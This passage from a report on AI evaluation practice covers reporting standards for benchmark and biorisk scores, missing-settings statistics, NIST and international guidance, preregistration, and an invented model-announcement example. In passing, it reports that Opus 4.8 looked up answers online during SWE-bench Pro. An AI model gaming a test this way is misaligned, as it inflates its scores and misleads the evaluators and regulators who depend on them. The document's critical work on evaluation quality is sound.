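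Of the 23 criteria, 16 were at least partly met by one or more reports, and eight of those were fully met by at least one. No report even partly met the other seven. None included a sample question, a full description of the elicitation, or a concrete statement of which results would have led to a different conclusion. Without that statement, a reader can't tell whether any result would have changed the company's conclusion.

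Individual tests met fewer criteria than the combined figure suggests. The best-documented test in the o3 report at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria, compared with 11 of 23 for the best in the Opus 4 report and 5 of 19 for the best in the Gemini report. The reports also left out different information. For the virology test, Google DeepMind gave the uncertainty of its score but no human result for comparison, while OpenAI and Anthropic gave a human result but not the uncertainty.

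Google DeepMind compared Gemini's scores with those of earlier Gemini models but not with human results, so readers could see that the model had improved but not how dangerous its capabilities were. When Reed and colleagues added scores from human experts, Gemini was ahead on three of six tests and plausibly level on the other three. The virology comparison is unequal because the experts took a harder version of the test than Gemini did.

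These findings cover how companies reported their tests, not how good the tests were. A company may have tested its model well but written little about it, partly to avoid helping attackers. The sample is also small and more than a year old, and Reed and colleagues think reports have generally become more detailed since. They helped write STREAM, the standard they graded the companies against. But they chose these reports for being among the most detailed at the time, so many others would probably have scored lower.

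### Is the harm overstated?

There is a good case that unreliable launch scores rarely lead to wrong threshold decisions. The main laws use computing power and revenue to decide which developers they cover, and public examples of a government basing a decision on a developer's own headline score are hard to find. The US institute CAISI ran its own tests when it evaluated DeepSeek's models. The European Commission's guidelines do invite benchmark results from companies that want to escape the systemic-risk rules, so a misleading score could influence a decision there, although this is not known to have happened.

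On 12 June 2026, Anthropic disabled Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after the US government ordered it to suspend access for foreign nationals. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* reports that the company cut off all customers. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* notes that the government had not published the order, which by Anthropic's account cited national security authorities. Outsiders therefore can't check how much the order depended on claims about the models' abilities, or whether those claims were accurate.

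California has come closest to a legal test of a company's capability assessment. Its AI safety law, SB 53, requires large developers to follow their published safety frameworks. For some models with High cybersecurity ability, OpenAI's framework requires special protections against the model acting on its own. Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* that the Midas Project accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without these protections. OpenAI replied that they apply only if a model can also work independently for long periods, and that GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown that it could.

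OpenAI acknowledged that it had no definitive test of long-range autonomy and relied on substitutes and expert judgement. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already led public benchmarks of autonomous work. That lead doesn't prove that OpenAI was wrong, because a model can lead such a benchmark and still be unable to work alone for as long as the periods the framework covers. This is a rare case in which a state-of-the-art claim became an argument about legal duties, but Nolan reported no finding of a violation, and the state's attorney general would not confirm or deny an investigation.

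Thresholds based on computing power avoid disputes about harnesses and contamination, but they can still lead to both kinds of error. *Frontier AI Auditing* cites the computing power needed for a model's initial training as an example of a substitute measure that can go wrong. It adds that a system trained on specialised data could be dangerous in one field while scoring poorly on general benchmarks. Such a system might also need too little computing power to reach a legal threshold. Once a law covers a developer, computing power doesn't determine which safeguards a model needs.

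Defenders of company decisions can also say that these decisions rest on many tests, so one bad score matters little. Sarma and colleagues similarly argue that combining several imperfect signals matters more than any single measure. Anthropic has moved in this direction. *Section 2*, a summary of part of the system card for its Claude Mythos Preview model, says the company's newer policy puts less weight on yes-or-no thresholds and more on an overall assessment of risk.

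Using several tests helps only if they don't all fail for the same reason, and how a company combines the results also matters. Suppose three tests with independent errors each flag a dangerous model 90% of the time and a harmless one 10% of the time. If the company acts only when all three tests flag a model, it misses a dangerous model 27% of the time, because the chance that all three flag it is 0.9³, or about 73%. If it acts when any one test flags a model, it almost never misses a dangerous one, but it gets a false alarm for a harmless model 27% of the time.

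OpenAI's approach to rating cybersecurity capability in February 2026 was closer to the stricter rule. The company required a model to do well on all three tests before considering it High, although staff also reviewed other evidence. GPT-5.2-Codex had stayed below High because it did not perform consistently enough. Under such a rule, a fault in one test can keep a dangerous model below the threshold even when the other two tests are sound. A weak harness is worse because it can lower all three scores at once.

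## Which reporting rules make scores comparable?

A regulator can account for a weak harness only if the developer's report describes it. Several groups have written rules, nearly all voluntary, for published scores. Most concern disclosure, but others would have evaluators commit to their settings before a test or let an outside body run it.

### What is missing from published results

Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, describe a reporting format and a website that fills it in automatically from existing databases. They automated the work because forms that people must fill in by hand have rarely been widely adopted. *EvalCards* (2025), a separate proposal, reports that it was difficult to gather consistent details even for three popular models.

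The format first addresses vague test names. For example, the website traces a GPT-5 score of 0.994 on "MATH" to the advanced questions in the MATH-500 version, as listed by the testing firm Artificial Analysis. A score on the full MATH test would have a different label, so readers would be less likely to compare the two directly.

The website covered 5,816 models, 635 benchmarks and about 102,000 results in 2026. Reuel and colleagues used it to count what was missing.

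| What they checked | Finding |
|---|---|
| Results without at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test | 96.5% |
| Results without the limit on output tokens | 95.6% |
| Results without the temperature | 93.9% |
| Results on agent tests without the test plan and limits | 100% |
| Typical (median) share of documentation fields with an entry, per benchmark | 10.7% |
| Pairs of a model and a benchmark with a result from only one party | 98.2% |

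The website had results from both the developer and an outside party for 180 model-benchmark pairs. The outside parties' records included 16.6% of the basic settings on average, while the developers' records included none.

These figures partly reflect what the website could collect. The format has 28 documentation fields, so 10.7% equals three of them. Many fields draw on a separate collection of benchmark descriptions, which covers only 211 of the 635 benchmarks. The typical benchmark therefore had no description there, even if its makers had written a thorough paper. The website may also miss settings that a developer gives only in a system card. Reuel and colleagues reply that any service using the same sources would find the same gaps.

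Scores differed by more than the website's 5% threshold in 94 of 181 groups of results from different organisations (51.9%). The share was only 7.2% among all pairs of a model and a benchmark with results from several parties, so it depends heavily on how the researchers group the results. The threshold also does not account for chance, which can easily produce a five-point gap on a test of 200 questions.

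The website lists developers' results whether or not they cooperate, so it requires nothing from them and its size is weak evidence of adoption. It gives no grades or pass marks, so the only pressure on developers comes from readers seeing the blanks. The team is working to connect it to Hugging Face, a large site for sharing models, and is in contact with CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute.

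### A checklist for dangerous abilities

STREAM, the standard for reporting chemical and biological tests, is much more demanding. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, set out 28 criteria, after consulting 23 experts from government, universities, civil society and AI companies. Each criterion has a minimum, which earns half a point, and further requirements for a full point. These are some of the criteria that bear on comparing scores:

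| Detail | Minimum | For full credit |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | Whether the company tested the version it released, and with which safeguards | If it tested only other versions, an estimate of how their abilities differ |
| Task subset | The number of tasks in the run | The size of the whole test and how the company chose the tasks |
| Elicitation | Prompting, sampling, tools and harness | A detailed account, with limits on time or tokens |
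| Uncertainty | A confidence interval or standard error | The number of runs |
| Meaning of the score | Whether it is strong evidence for or against a dangerous ability | Which scores would count as evidence, and whether the company chose them before the test |

A rule like the first would have required Meta to estimate how far its experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick differed from the public one. A rule like the second would cover cases like OpenAI's use of 477 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. These are only illustrations, since STREAM doesn't apply to chatbot rankings or programming tests. McCaslin and colleagues do think it would be fairly easy to extend to other dangerous abilities.

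All the information must be in the model report. If a benchmark's original paper gives the scores of human experts and the company's report omits them, the company gets no credit. This makes reports longer, but it saves readers from gathering the evidence from several documents.

McCaslin and colleagues expect following STREAM to take little extra work for a company that already tests carefully. They wrote sample answers and found that a few sentences were enough for many criteria, and they provide a three-page template. No company has published how long it takes. Evidence of adoption is also hard to find. In the comparison of three reports from spring 2025, seven of 23 criteria went entirely unmet, but those reports predate STREAM, so they don't show whether companies have followed it since.

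### What if the details are dangerous or secret?

Fully describing a biological weapons test could help someone build a weapon, and describing how testers got round a model's safeguards could help someone misuse the model. Under STREAM, a company may leave out such details without losing credit if it gives them to an independent party, such as a government institute, and that party confirms this in the report. A company can also black out parts of a sample question. Reed and colleagues add that publishing one question carries much less risk of contamination than publishing a whole test.

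*What information should AI evaluators share?*, a guide from Canada's industry department (ISED), advises evaluators to share different information with three audiences. The public should get enough to understand the result, trusted bodies such as government institutes should get more sensitive material under controls, and the developer should get the details of any weakness it needs to fix.

Trade secrets raise a similar problem. Reed and colleagues suggest that companies may say little about elicitation partly because their methods are commercially valuable. An independent party can confirm that the methods were good, but readers then have to trust that party and still can't compare the harness with a rival's. Secrecy also justifies withholding only a small part of the missing information, because a token limit, a temperature or the number of questions probably wouldn't help an attacker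 or a competitor very much.

### Guidance from governments

On 30 January 2026 the US standards institute (NIST) published NIST AI 800-2, a draft guide to automated tests, and asked for comments by 31 March. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes the guidance as voluntary and intended mainly for technical staff. According to Smith's *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices* (2026), evaluators should write down what they want to measure, report uncertainty and avoid claims that go beyond the test. The draft also includes a warning that a model with internet access can look up the answers, as Opus 4.8 did on SWE-bench Pro.

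In its *Comment on NIST AI 800-2* (2026), The Box Commons, an organisation that promotes safety credentials for AI agents, praises the NIST draft for treating an agent's harness and budget as settings to control. It objects that the draft contains too little for non-technical readers, such as insurers, who increasingly rely on test results. Evaluation Cards offers one way to address this, a summary view with plain statements such as "How this model was prompted during testing is not documented."

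Ten governments and institutions, including the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union, built on the draft in July. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, 2026) tells outside evaluators to record the model version, the hosting provider, the exact test code and all relevant settings, and to keep full logs. These records would help with the hosting faults Epoch AI found, such as providers cutting answers short. The guide is advisory, and the network reports no figures on how many evaluators follow it.

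The guide also addresses the objection that standard settings may understate a new model's ability. Scoring should be the same for every model, but prompts and other settings may differ if the purpose is to find out what each model can do, because results from a prompt that suits a model badly are poor evidence of its ability. ARC Prize uses two labelled harnesses for much the same reason.

The guide is the most detailed international advice, but it mostly leaves out tests of agents and refers evaluators to the NIST draft and other documents for those. Evaluators most need advice on these tests, because the worst disputes over harnesses have been about agents.

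Both governments' guides call for reporting scores with intervals. ISED gives the example of a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly, which gives a 95% interval of 74% to 89%. A rival that answers 87 correctly might be no better, unless a paired comparison shows otherwise. NIST has published a more advanced method that estimates both how hard each question is and how well each model does (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026). NIST tried it on results from 22 models and says it often measures uncertainty more precisely than current techniques.

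The EU's Code of Practice is stricter than this advice. It requires companies that sign it to show that their evaluations are valid and that others can reproduce the results.

### Settings fixed before the test

Disclosure alone doesn't prevent a company from trying ten harnesses and reporting only the best result. Preregistration addresses this by having evaluators commit to their methods in advance. In the international network's version, evaluators write, review and approve the planned experiments and a draft report before they start working with the model.

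Evaluators still need to adjust their prompts and fix bugs, so the network suggests dividing the tasks into three sets. Evaluators explore with two to five tasks, adjust their settings on 70% to 80% of the tasks, and use the remaining 20% to 30% only for the final score. The network says that testing on the tasks used for adjustment is one of the most common and consequential mistakes evaluators make.

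Setting tasks aside for adjustments makes the final score less precise. If a model scores 76% on all 500 tasks of a benchmark, the 95% interval is about plus or minus 3.7 points. With only 125 tasks left for the final test, it is about plus or minus 7.5 points. The network treats its percentages as a rough guide, and evaluators with a large benchmark can set aside a smaller share.

Preregistration appears to be rare. None of the 635 benchmarks on the Evaluation Cards website had a link to a preregistered plan, although the website may not have collected the links. Reuel and colleagues did preregister their review of research on AI evaluation.

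Companies can reasonably object to fixing their conclusions as well as their settings, because a threshold decision depends on many tests and some judgement. Reed and colleagues suggest that a company publish in advance a set of results that would make it more worried, but remain free to revise its interpretation as it learns more. At the time of their study, Anthropic was already publishing thresholds for individual tests, but didn't say how it would combine the results.

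### Tests run by an outside body

An outside body can keep its questions secret and test every model under the same conditions. NIST began such a programme, Artificial Intelligence Technology Evaluation (AITE), in summer 2026. Bordoloi (2026) reports in *NIST Launches AI Evaluation Program With Secure Testbed for Model Assessment* that the programme starts with models that analyse images, in three fields including quantum science. AITE therefore can't yet settle disputes about programming or cybersecurity.

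Participation in NIST's AI model evaluation programme is voluntary, so a company that expects to do badly can stay away. The first of its four phases accepts only a few outside models. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* reports that NIST warned against reading too much into the early results, because the programme has few tests so far.

Outside evaluators have their own standard for independence and openness, AEF-1, from the AI Evaluator Forum. SecureBio, which helped write it, says it follows the standard in every model assessment. SecureBio tested GPT-5.6 Sol before release and has published reports separately from the developers.

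Secret questions become less useful over time as they are exposed on developers' servers and developers submit models repeatedly, as Baidu did. If part of a test is published, developers can also use it to generate similar questions for training. ISED concludes that only withholding a large share of the questions substantially reduces contamination, but evaluators still disagree about how large that share should be.

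The remedy is to limit submissions and keep writing new questions, which NIST plans to do as AITE grows. This is expensive, and it makes scores from different years hard to compare unless the evaluator also runs some older models on the new questions. A company can't easily run a rival's withdrawn model, which is another reason to give the job to a permanent body.

### Does a complete report make a test valid?

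A company could describe a test fully and accurately even if the test is bad. McCaslin and colleagues acknowledge that a report can meet their standard even if its tests are "highly flawed". Fully disclosing the harness and budget for SWE-bench Pro, for example, would not have fixed its faulty tasks.

Biological tests have a similar problem, because models quickly reach top scores on published benchmarks and it is unclear what a high score means for the real danger. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* found that benchmarks made up about 40% of Anthropic's biological risk evaluations, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. In a broader comment on NIST's draft, Princeton researchers called accuracy "necessary but insufficient" and wanted evaluators to measure reliability as well.

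Reporting rules do not remove the incentive to win. Eriksson and colleagues blame many faults in benchmarks on a competitive culture that values the best score over wider concerns. ISED warns that rigid rules can encourage gaming, for example if a company learns to fill in every field without telling readers much. McCaslin and colleagues tried to prevent this by replacing vague questions with specific ones, such as whether anyone had independently reviewed the answer key.

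The best argument for reporting rules is that they help outsiders find bad tests. OpenAI stated which version of the virology test it had used for o3, so Reed and colleagues could show that an easier format had hidden an improvement. If OpenAI had published only the score of 59%, they would have had much less information.

### A launch claim that a regulator could use

Oh (2026), in *State-of-the-Art Claims Require State-of-the-Art Evidence*, proposes that researchers match the wording of a claim to its evidence. This is the easiest rule to follow because it requires no new experiments. Oh thinks individual authors have little reason to change while their competitors keep making bold claims, so he or she wants conferences to set the rule. But AI companies announce most of their models in blog posts, which no conference reviews, so a regulator or a customer would have to ask them to follow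 the same rule.

Suppose a company announces, "Our model is state of the art in coding, at 76%." Here is a version that a regulator could use, with invented names and results:

> On 10 November 2026, Larkspur 3 (October release, high reasoning effort) solved 380 of 500 tasks in PatchTest 2.0, or 76.0% (95% interval: 72% to 80%). The full test has 640 tasks. We left out 40 that its maintainers list as faulty and a random 100 that we used to adjust our settings. We published the final settings a week before the test. Every model used the public harness BasicAgent 1.4, with one attempt and at most $2 per task, and had no access to the internet or the projects' later history. We ran three rivals ourselves. The best, Thornbill 5, solved 371 tasks, so our lead is 1.8 points (95% interval: −1.8 to 5.4). Of the 500 tasks, 120 are newer than the training data of all four models. Larkspur 3 solved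 82 of these and Thornbill 5 solved 84. In a separate run with our own harness and up to $20 per task, Larkspur 3 solved 412 of the 500 tasks (82.4%).

The claim no longer includes the words "state of the art" because chance could explain Larkspur 3's lead over Thornbill 5. The interval for the lead comes from a paired comparison, in which Larkspur 3 solved 46 tasks that Thornbill 5 did not, and Thornbill 5 solved 37 that Larkspur 3 did not. An accurate headline would be "Larkspur 3 had the highest score of four models on PatchTest, by a margin that may be due to chance."

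The exposure check gives a regulator another reason for caution. Larkspur 3's whole lead comes from the 380 older tasks, which it may have seen in training. Both models did worse on the newer tasks, so those are probably harder, and Thornbill 5's two-task lead on them is too small to show that it is better. But the company has no evidence that Larkspur 3's lead would hold on new work.

When judging how dangerous Larkspur 3 is, the regulator should give more weight to the 82.4%, because it is closer to the most the model can do. At the stated limits, the four standard runs would cost at most $4,000 and the extra run at most $10,000, not counting staff time or the tasks used to adjust the settings.
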